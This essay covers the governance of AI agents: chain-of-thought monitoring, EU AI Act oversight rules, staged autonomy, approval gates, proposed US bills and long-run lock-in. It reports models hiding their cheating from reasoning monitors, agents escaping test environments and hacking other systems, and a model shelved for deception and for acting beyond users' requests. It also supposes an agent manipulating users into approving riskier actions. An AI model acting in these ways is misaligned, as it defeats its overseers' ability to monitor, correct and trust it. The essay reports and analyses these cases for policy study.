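Many models work through a problem in ordinary text before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model search it for signs of cheating. A model could instead pass internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. This might be more efficient, but developers would have much less text to check.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. But when they trained the model not to reason about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Reasoning can therefore lose its value for monitoring even if it stays in readable English.

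Readable reasoning is partly a legacy of models built to write for people, and this legacy makes agents easier to supervise. A developer that gave up readable reasoning could return to it in a later model. But if unreadable reasoning worked better, a developer that returned alone would be selling a weaker product than its competitors.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. An agent that repairs a shop's code would usually fall outside this requirement.

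Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior and resist trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

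Suppose a recruitment agent takes 3,000 steps in five hours. Reviewing each step for ten seconds would take more than eight hours, so one person couldn't keep up. Article 14 doesn't generally require this kind of review. Its strictest rule, that two people confirm a match, applies to certain biometric identification systems. A stop button also has limits. The agent takes ten steps a minute, so a supervisor who notices a problem after five minutes stops it 50 steps late. If it has already sent rejections to applicants, deleting a file won't be enough to reverse its output.

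The EU AI Act requires people to oversee an agent but is flexible about how they do it. A company could use a second AI system to flag suspicious steps, but that system couldn't be the only overseer, even if it caught more errors than any person. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the oversight requirement could outlast the conditions that made it sensible. The requirement could also preserve the human skill that a firm needs when its automated checks fail.

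### Agents that left their test environments

These rules can be hard to apply to agents, as a current dispute shows. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing.

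The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The drafters seem to have had in mind a company that decides to run such a trial, rather than an agent that leaves its test environment without anyone deciding to test it in the real world.

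The companies could therefore argue that the exemption had always covered them. Regulators could reply that it makes sense only while the effects stay inside the laboratory. They could also cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to address systemic risks from development as well as from sale and use. The Article 55 argument is probably stronger if the agent ran on a model already on the market.

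If the exemption holds, later agents could face the least regulation at the stage when developers know least about them. Other laws, including computer crime laws, would still apply.

### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 over a mistake by its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care.

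The case concerned a tool, since the chatbot gave information and Moffatt acted on it, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, a company would have trouble arguing that it is responsible for what its software tells customers but not for what its software does to them. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using one version of that argument as a defense, namely that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

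It is less clear how the shop, the agent's developer and the model's developer should divide the cost. Contracts will often decide. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. But it covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so it wouldn't cover customers whom an agent charged twice.

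Liability law can also preserve habits from the tool stage. Courts that ask whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do. If most shops have a person check refunds above $500, a shop that lets an agent approve them alone may look careless, even if its agent makes fewer mistakes than the people checking refunds at other shops. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging that shop more.

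### Which choices would be hardest to reverse?

The table applies the four questions about lock-in to each choice, starting with the one that seems hardest to reverse. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how hard most of these choices are to reverse.

| Choice | Increasing returns? | Cost of switching | Is a better option known? | Would waiting help people learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
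| A protocol's rules on identity and permission | Strong | Agents and programs everywhere must change or use converters | Not yet | Partly; many faults appear only in use |
| Human oversight under Article 14 | Moderate, as suppliers design for the whole EU market | New legislation and redesigned products | Automated checks may suit some work | Yes, if companies test the alternatives |
| Giving up readable reasoning | Moderate, through competition | New models, perhaps with worse performance | Depends on how much efficiency it would gain | Yes, while the reasoning stays readable |
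| Building software production around one agent | Strong inside the firm, weak outside | Months or years of rebuilding and retraining | Often, as new models arrive | Yes, with good tests |
| Liability rules | Weak | New laws or court decisions in each country | Unclear | Yes, as cases accumulate |
| The model behind an agent | Weak | Up to about six months in DoorDash's hardest case | Often | Yes, with good tests |

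Protocols would bind later agents most because no one can change them for everybody. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can publish a new version, but thousands of companies have to adopt it. EU lawmakers can change Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, for the whole market, and they delayed its start date within months of the Commission proposing the delay. Removing the requirement would be far more controversial than delaying it.

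The second and third places could easily be swapped. Developers could return to text with little loss if unreadable reasoning turned out to be only slightly more efficient, but if it were much more efficient, the move away from text might be harder to reverse than anything in European law.

How hard a choice is to reverse is also a poor guide to how much harm it could do. An awkward identity field may be permanent but require only some extra programming from companies. Losing readable reasoning for two years could do more damage if those were the years when developers most needed to know what their agents were planning.

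## How could autonomy be granted in stages and taken back?

Protocols, laws and habits are hard to reverse partly because nobody prepares to reverse them. Staged autonomy is an attempt to prepare by giving a system more independence in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. If this works, people can use agents early, learn from them and still change their minds.

The owner of the online shop could let an agent pay refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone, and raise the limit to $500 once staff have checked 3,000 of its refunds and found no serious mistakes. The owner makes that decision, not the agent's supplier. If the agent refunds two people who never bought anything in the same week, or if the supplier changes the underlying model, the limit drops back to $50.

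This plan has the four parts that any staged scheme needs: a level of autonomy, the evidence required for it, someone who decides, and an event that triggers rollback. An owner who doesn't need evidence will raise the limit whenever they are busy, and the limit will never come down without a trigger. Most published proposals describe only one or two of these parts in detail.

### Certificates for agents

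Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role and propose "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The third party could be a government body, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. It runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for a better agent or a better case.

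Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting. If the shop gives its refund agent a new tool that can edit the customer database, the certificate is no longer valid and the developer has to apply again, though small updates could go through faster. Other developers and agents can read the certificate, so a bank's agent could find out whether the shop's agent will consult a person during a dispute.

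A certified agent could consult its user at every stage and still recommend the wrong refund each time. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could use an autonomy case to support a safety case, a broader argument that the system is safe in a given setting. They explain what happens to a certificate when an agent changes, but not when an unchanged agent turns out to cause harm. A shop would want the certificate to lapse in that case too.

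### Limits that no track record can lift

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building the final stage, full autonomy. They rank systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model supplies text and has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses which function to run, then whether to keep going. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They reviewed 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, with no clear benefit from full autonomy.

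Their own review finds that efficiency and assistance to the user can also increase with autonomy, which complicates that conclusion. The claim is more convincing if it means that systems under some human control could provide most of the same benefits.

The top of the scale is also hard to apply to programming. A coding agent that writes and runs a correction for the double charges already fits the top level, because it is writing and running new code, even if a developer approves every step. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues narrow their target to systems that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that wording, the shop could keep its coding agent as long as the agent works in a restricted environment that it can't change.

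They cite a false alarm in 1980 to show the value of human control. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own account of a refund has no second source to compare it with, so a requirement for human approval should also specify what information the reviewer gets to see.

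In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre instead proposes keeping a "gate" closed to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying, and thinks those with two need major effort to manage. Under this rule, the refund agent could have a great deal of autonomy because its job is narrow. A general model that plans as well as any expert could answer questions but wouldn't be allowed to act freely.

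Aguirre sets the most demanding standard of evidence, requiring developers to guarantee limits on what a system can do to the extent that it acts alone. Aguirre defines a guarantee as the probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe that figure. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI has become much better at formal proof since Aguirre wrote. But a proof that the shutdown command works wouldn't show that the shop could still issue refunds after a shutdown.

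AGI could still be allowed later. Aguirre argues for waiting because almost everyone could still enjoy the rewards of safe AGI later, whereas a rushed attempt could end in catastrophe. He accepts that slower medical progress would be a real loss. People who died before a cure arrived would miss those rewards, so the number who benefit depends on how long the wait lasts.

### Trust that grows with experience

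Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic says it expects to widen the range of things its models may do on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would get more autonomy in stages as trust grows, but the constitution has no test for deciding when trust has grown enough. Anthropic makes that decision, and it profits from more capable agents. The company also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it. That would make autonomy easy to take back if training works as intended, but Anthropic needs another way to stop the model if it doesn't.

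In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. It advises them to limit what each agent can access, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. A shop could turn this advice directly into a rule about refunds. But each organisation sets its own thresholds, so an owner who wants to save on staff can choose lenient ones.

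### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed legally binding gates. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff use them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

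The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating stages of autonomy. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could require companies to keep specified levels of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors say the bill sets minimum standards that states may exceed and includes civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models.

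The Commerce Secretary would get those emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If agents' time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. Evaluators would then apply the rules to agents very different from those Congress had in mind.

A separate proposal covers only taking autonomy back. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

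These bills would do little about ordinary agents. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A refund agent falls far below that threshold. The shop's model might have to pass a federal review, but the shop would still decide whether anyone checks the refunds.

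| Proposal | Autonomy allowed | Evidence | Who decides | What triggers rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificates | Up to the certified level | An autonomy case and private tests | An outside certifier | A change in the agent or its setting |
| Aguirre's gate | No system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent | A failure probability, with reasons to believe it | Governments, mainly | Not specified |
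| Mitchell and colleagues | Some human control always remains | Checks that agents stay within set limits | Developers and policymakers | A person uses an override |
| Anthropic's constitution | More as trust grows | No fixed test | Anthropic | Anthropic's judgement |
| Singapore's framework | Limits chosen for each agent | Testing and monitoring | The organisation using the agent | Chosen by the organisation |
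| SAFE AI Act | Models that meet federal standards, with required oversight | Tests by government evaluators | The Commerce Department | An emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Release of approved models | Tests by independent organisations | A federal regulator | A finding that a model is dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Release without binding federal safety standards | Tests by independent organisations | Developers, unless the government blocks a model | A finding that a model is dangerous |

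The right-hand column has the least detail. The certificates have a precise trigger, but only for changes in the agent, and the bills mostly cover emergencies. None of the eight sets out what should happen when an agent gradually gets worse at an ordinary job.

### Does good conduct at one stage predict the next?

Every scheme in the table that lets autonomy grow assumes that an agent which behaves well with a little independence will behave well with more. Suppose the refund agent has completed its 3,000 refunds without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the refunds are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

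(1 − p)^3000

This equals 5% when p is just under 0.1%, so the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The same rule limited what Tesla's driverless miles could prove.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 still allows 1,000 failures in a million refunds. That may be fine for payments of $50, but it is far too many if each failure publishes a customer's medical history. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million tasks without a failure. At 100 refunds a day, the shop would need 30 days to complete the first 3,000 and 82 years to complete three million. Trials therefore can't establish that level of safety for an agent that works on a small scale.

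The owner also has to decide in advance what happens after a mistake. If the agent fails once, it needs about 4,750 refunds in total to support the same bound. An owner who restarts the count after each failure and stops at the first clean run of 3,000 will eventually approve even an agent with a failure rate well above one in 1,000.

Independence is a strong assumption too. Suppose the 3,000 refunds concern only 100 products, and the agent always handles a given product's refunds the same way. The owner has then seen only 100 independent cases. Even if the agent made no mistakes in those cases, it could still be wrong about 3% of products, or 30,000 refunds in a million.

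A bigger difficulty is that an agent given more autonomy also gets different tasks. At the first stage, staff deal with the unusual requests, such as one from a customer who paid with two cards and has since moved abroad. Suppose the agent never fails on routine refunds but fails on one in five unusual ones, and only one in 10,000 of the requests that reach it is unusual. It then has a 94% chance of completing 3,000 refunds without a failure. The owner then lets it handle every request, and one in 50 of these is unusual. Its failure rate rises to 0.4%, four times the bound, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

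Longer tasks raise the rate in another way. If an agent makes a serious error in one step out of 1,000, a person who checks each step may catch it before it matters. At the same error rate, an agent that carries out 50-step tasks without checks makes at least one serious error in about 5% of them. Mitchell and colleagues add that actions which look safe one by one can be harmful in combination, and a count of errors per step would not include that harm.

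The statistics also depend on the agent behaving the same whether or not anyone is watching. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A clean record would add to this risk because it makes the user inattentive.

The owner can get better evidence by testing the next stage before granting it. For a month, the agent could decide every refund up to $500, including the unusual ones, while staff make the real decisions without seeing its answers. The owner would learn how it handles the new tasks without paying for its mistakes. This wouldn't show what the agent does after one of its own mistakes, or how customers behave once they discover that a program approves their refunds. A small live trial could test both. The last few increases in autonomy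 should probably be smaller than the first ones, because less of the earlier evidence applies to them.

### How gates worked in 2026

AI companies have already stopped models at gates, mostly ones they set themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests of an upcoming model called Astra and said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted without proof that the model was dangerous. A gate should treat an unclear result as a reason to stop, because testers can rarely be certain.

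A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed for reasons more closely related to autonomy. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised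 scope and one on reporting its own actions.

Those two weaknesses matter more as people check less. A developer who approves each command can refuse one that goes too far, but a developer who only reads a summary the next morning has to rely on that summary. The model was supposed to need less supervision, yet in tests it did worse than the previous model on the two things that would have made less supervision reasonable. If OpenAI had judged the model only by how many tasks it completed, it might well have passed.

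GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, but a scheme that builds up trust from one version to the next would have given it credit for the earlier model's conduct. A new model needs its own evidence, as Feng and colleagues require for certificates.

The case is good evidence that a company can refuse a step despite strong commercial reasons to take it, but weaker evidence about rollback. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody had to give it up. Google likewise had no customers to disappoint when it dropped its highway system. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

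A gate is also less useful if the developer responds to a failure by training the model until it passes the same tests, instead of looking for the cause of the deception. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained not to reason about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. A second attempt at a gate should therefore include tests that the developer hasn't trained against, which outsiders are better able to keep secret.

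### When a model is safe because it is weak

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows a weakness in evidence that a model has done no harm. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it based its confidence mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. METR considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

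A simple calculation shows why that kind of reassurance fades. Catastrophic harm of this sort requires that a model attempts something very damaging and that it succeeds:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attempt is 5% and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1%, so the overall risk is 0.05%. If a more capable model is no more likely to make an attempt but would succeed 40% of the time, the risk rises to 2%, even though nobody has relaxed a rule. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, the chance of an attempt would have to fall from 5% to 0.125%, and somebody would have to find evidence that it had.

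Under a staged scheme, a weak agent that would misuse a payment system but can't work out how will build up the same clean record as a trustworthy one. The owner then gives it more freedom and, a few months later, a more capable model. The agent's record was clean only because it couldn't misuse the system, and both changes make misuse easier. Anthropic's plan to widen autonomy as trust grows has to deal with this, since the company's models are improving at the same time.

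Evidence from an early stage is more useful if it concerns something that will still hold when the agent becomes more capable. A payment limit that the bank enforces, for example, works however clever the agent is. Testing whether the agent respects a limit it could easily break is also informative, because it measures what the agent does when it has a choice. The number of days without an incident is much less informative.

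METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whoever decides on each stage of autonomy therefore needs to see more than the developer chooses to publish.

### Gates that become formalities

An approval requirement can remain in place long after it stops preventing anything. Users of coding agents already approve nearly every permission prompt, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless approval as an unsolved problem for level 4 agents. Institutions can also fall into the habit of approving almost everything.

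Capacity is one reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for testing models before release, concludes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI lacks the staff and tools to keep up with new models, it must either delay releases or approve models it hasn't properly examined. Companies will complain about delays, but a careless approval will probably go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

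The volume would be much larger for certificates than for models. A company with 40 agents that changes each one's model, prompts or tools once a month would need 480 renewals a year. A faster procedure for small updates would help, but it would also give developers an incentive to describe their updates as small. The length of an update doesn't show how important it is, because one new sentence in a prompt can change when an agent asks for approval.

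Proposals also disagree about who should do the testing. Feng and colleagues would let companies issue certificates for profit, but a developer could then shop around for a lenient certifier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government has to provide independent testing at first because no private market for it exists yet. Under its proposal, approved private testers could take over gradually, but the government should always be able to act when they fail. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that with only about five leading AI companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing.

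That seems right for a handful of frontier models, but it won't work for every refund agent. Most shops can check their refunds without a certificate if they have good records and somebody with a reason to read them. Liability can provide that reason, because an owner whose shop pays for every wrong refund will care whether the monthly review is real. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm is what would give the other duties consequences, though the proposal it reviewed states this only as a principle.

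### Rivals who skip the gate

A company that stops at a gate may lose customers to one that doesn't. The two leading American developers took opposite positions in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, which made a delay more expensive.

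The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped anything, since its models and safeguards may have been better, and OpenAI had found a particular problem with Astra. But when each company writes its own test, outsiders can't tell whether a company that passed met a demanding standard or an easy one.

One answer is to make everyone pass the same gate, and many people in the industry want something like this. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response. The bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems carry out AI research, which would help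 in deciding where to put a gate but wouldn't stop anyone from going past it.

Companies' support for a common gate also weakens when the details affect their own products. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim adds that the bill arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. A government can end up with less control than before if a gate replaces its existing powers with narrower ones.

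Certificates could reverse some of the pressure to skip checks. If banks' agents refused to deal with uncertified agents, a shop would lose business by not getting its agent certified. Each bank that joined would make the certificate more valuable to shops, and each certified shop would make it easier for the next bank to insist. Because of these increasing returns, an early standard could become permanent, which would be good if it tested the right things. A standard that tested how often an agent displays a prompt would cause problems for decades.

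### Keeping withdrawal affordable

The hardest objection to staged autonomy is that people come to depend on each stage. Suppose the refund agent develops a fault that will probably cost the shop $10,000 before the supplier fixes it. In the first month, the shop can withdraw the agent for $2,000, because its staff still know how to do the work. Three years later, those staff have left, and withdrawing the agent would cost $40,000 in hiring, training and delay. A rational owner would withdraw the agent in the first month but put up with the fault three years later, even if the rule about when to withdraw it had not changed.

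A rollback trigger is therefore no more useful than the alternative to the agent. Designers can keep that alternative available in several ways, none of which requires a new law.

The agent's right to pay refunds could expire every 90 days unless the owner renews it after looking at new evidence. Under an open-ended permission, anyone who wants to take autonomy away has to argue for it, often against colleagues who like the agent. An expiry date shifts that burden to those who want the agent to keep its autonomy. It also prompts a review after changes that the supplier never announces, such as a new kind of fraud or the departure of the last employee who understood the refund rules.

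Renewal can become a formality like any other approval. The owner can make that less likely by requiring a new random sample of refunds to be checked before each renewal. When approval expires, the agent should drop to a lower level of autonomy instead of being switched off, since stopping halfway through a batch of payments may do more harm than continuing. California did something similar when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still allowed tests with safety drivers.

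*Automatic triggers.* If the owner decides in advance that two fraudulent refunds in a week will lower the limit to $50, the software can enforce that rule. Claude Code already returns to manual approval after a set number of blocked actions. Automatic triggers avoid an argument just after a failure, but they work only for failures that the software can detect. They also need thresholds that chance alone will rarely cross, or staff will soon switch them off.

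*Rehearsed withdrawal.* One day a month, the shop could turn the agent off without warning and count how many refunds the staff complete by evening. If they complete 90% of the usual number in January and 40% in June, the owner learns that the shop is losing its ability to roll back, and still has time to act. Rehearsals would also give a government some evidence of how likely it is to succeed in withdrawing unsafe agents, which it could only guess at in the earlier example. Because a day without agents is much easier than a month, an occasional longer rehearsal would be more informative.

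A company that rents its agent should also rehearse losing its supplier. If the government ordered a model shut down in an emergency, every business using it would need a replacement on the same day, and the government might hesitate to give the order for that reason. Businesses that had already tested a second model would cope better with a shutdown, and the government would have less reason to hesitate.

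The shop could preserve a manual alternative by keeping one trained employee who does some of the refunds by hand. Say this costs $1,000 a month and reduces the cost of withdrawing the agent from $40,000 to $4,000. When the $10,000 fault appears, the shop now withdraws the agent instead of tolerating the fault, which saves $6,000. The arrangement pays for itself only if such faults occur more than once every six months. Faults that frequent would be a bad sign for most refund agents, so the owner may reasonably decide not to keep a manual alternative.

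The employee is easier to justify when the agent can do serious damage. If a fault would cost $500,000, the shop will withdraw the agent with or without the employee, but having the employee saves $36,000 in withdrawal costs. One such fault in three years is then enough to justify the expense. This excludes the harm the agent does while a shop without the employee prepares to replace it. If that harm costs $10,000 a day, a three-week delay would add $210,000.

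The employee also has to do enough of the work to stay good at it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, that can mean most of the tasks if the skill decays quickly. Businesses that adopted an agent to save labour will find this expensive, and competitors that don't keep such an employee will have lower costs until they need to withdraw an agent. A regulator could require all hospitals or power companies to bear the cost, just as it can require them to have backup generators.

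## How long could the effects of an early path last?

A company that builds its software around one supplier's agent may need months or years to switch to another, while the track gauge of the first railways has lasted almost two centuries. Some philosophers think the effects of choices about AI could last far longer, perhaps as long as civilisation does. If they are right, the tool stage could affect far more people than are alive today, even if it influences later agents only slightly.

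### The "wash out" objection

Many people say that the effects of present choices "wash out" over long periods. This can mean that the effects shrink to nothing. It can also mean that they last, but nobody can foresee whether they will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms cancel in any estimate.

Some historical evidence suggests that effects shrink over time. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* describes studies that compared the areas of Japan and Vietnam that American bombers hit hardest with those they hit least. Half a century later, the areas showed no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other effects seem to have lasted. The plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women, and the slave trade may have reduced trust in the African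 regions it hit hardest. But other researchers dispute many such findings.

These studies compare places, so they would miss a change that affected the whole world equally. The bombing also helped end a war, and Thorstad doesn't claim that ending it had no lasting effects.

The problem of foresight is harder to get around. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, yet it is still difficult to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad uses a formula from economics to show what this does to a forecast. Suppose we start with no idea whether an action will do good or harm in the long run, and then a forecast puts its value at s. We should expect a value of

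s / (1 + N/V)

where V is the variance of the real effects of such actions and N is the variance of the forecast's errors. If the forecast is 100 and the two variances are equal, we should expect 50. If N is 99 times V, we should expect 1. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models errors that grow as forecasts reach further ahead, so a distant benefit can count for less than a near one even when it is potentially much bigger.

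The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that expected effects more than a billion years away shouldn't influence our decisions at all. Small risks add up over such periods. An arrangement with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk is only 1% per million years, the arrangement has the same 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

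### MacAskill's reply

The philosopher William MacAskill answers the objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

Past societies have changed constantly, but MacAskill thinks this could stop, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and still comes to rest. Rulers have lost control because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that reliably kept to their goals. Inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also upset their plans. AGI could remove many of these obstacles within years or decades if it led to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get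 set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, puts the chance of such an explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

MacAskill also argues that some people apply the objection inconsistently. They doubt that anyone can predictably improve the distant future but still want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of that future. AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so judging a takeover to be worse requires the kind of comparison between long futures that they doubt anyone can make.

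Control wouldn't need to be permanent from the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can probably hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, use those to secure another 40, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, they have about a 35% chance of still being in charge after ten stages, or 10,230 years. With a constant risk of 1% a year, their chance of lasting that long would be practically zero.

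If the risk halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, their chance of survival never falls below 81%. Writing f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on for the risk in each stage, the chance of lasting forever is

(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

This stays above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total, here 20%. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on whether people in power can keep making themselves safer. No past ruler has done so for long, though none had the technology MacAskill has in mind.

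### How AI could keep an institution's goals fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution might avoid changing its goals. They use "lock-in" differently from economists. In their sense, a feature of society locks in when far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. A dictator who could change the law without losing anything, but never will, can therefore lock in a society.

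As MacAskill retells their argument, a dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to want to enforce it, and make all police and military AI obey that AGI. The power could store copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working systems learned and changed, reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

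Copying would protect an institution much better than human memory does. If five copies each have an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the institution replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. But copying would also preserve a mistaken goal, and it doesn't help if the people who control the copies delete them all. The institution would need alignment that people could trust for centuries and enforcement that nobody could defeat. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that nobody is close to achieving that kind of alignment.

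### Would it matter whether tools came first?

MacAskill lists seven mechanisms but doesn't discuss whether supervised tools come before agents, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Mechanism | Why its effects could last | Does it matter whether tools come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions enforced by AI | AI keeps checking for changes in their goals | Yes, mainly for when they become possible |
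| Concentrated power | No rival is left to force a change | Yes, but the effect could go either way |
| Design of new beings | Their makers choose their values | Possibly, if habits pass to later models |
| Immortality | Rulers no longer die | Probably not |
| Self-modification | People fix their own beliefs | Probably not |
| Extreme technological progress | No new inventions upset those in power | Probably only for the timing |
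| Strong defences | Nobody can conquer anybody else | Only if it affects who is ahead at the start |

AI can enforce a constitution against people's wishes only if it can act without their approval. As long as officers review all its orders before they take effect, they can block any of them. A tool stage would therefore delay an institution that uses AI to enforce a constitution, but it wouldn't obviously change the constitution's contents. A permanent worldwide ban on agents might need agents to enforce it, so people who wanted to keep tools forever could end up building this kind of institution.

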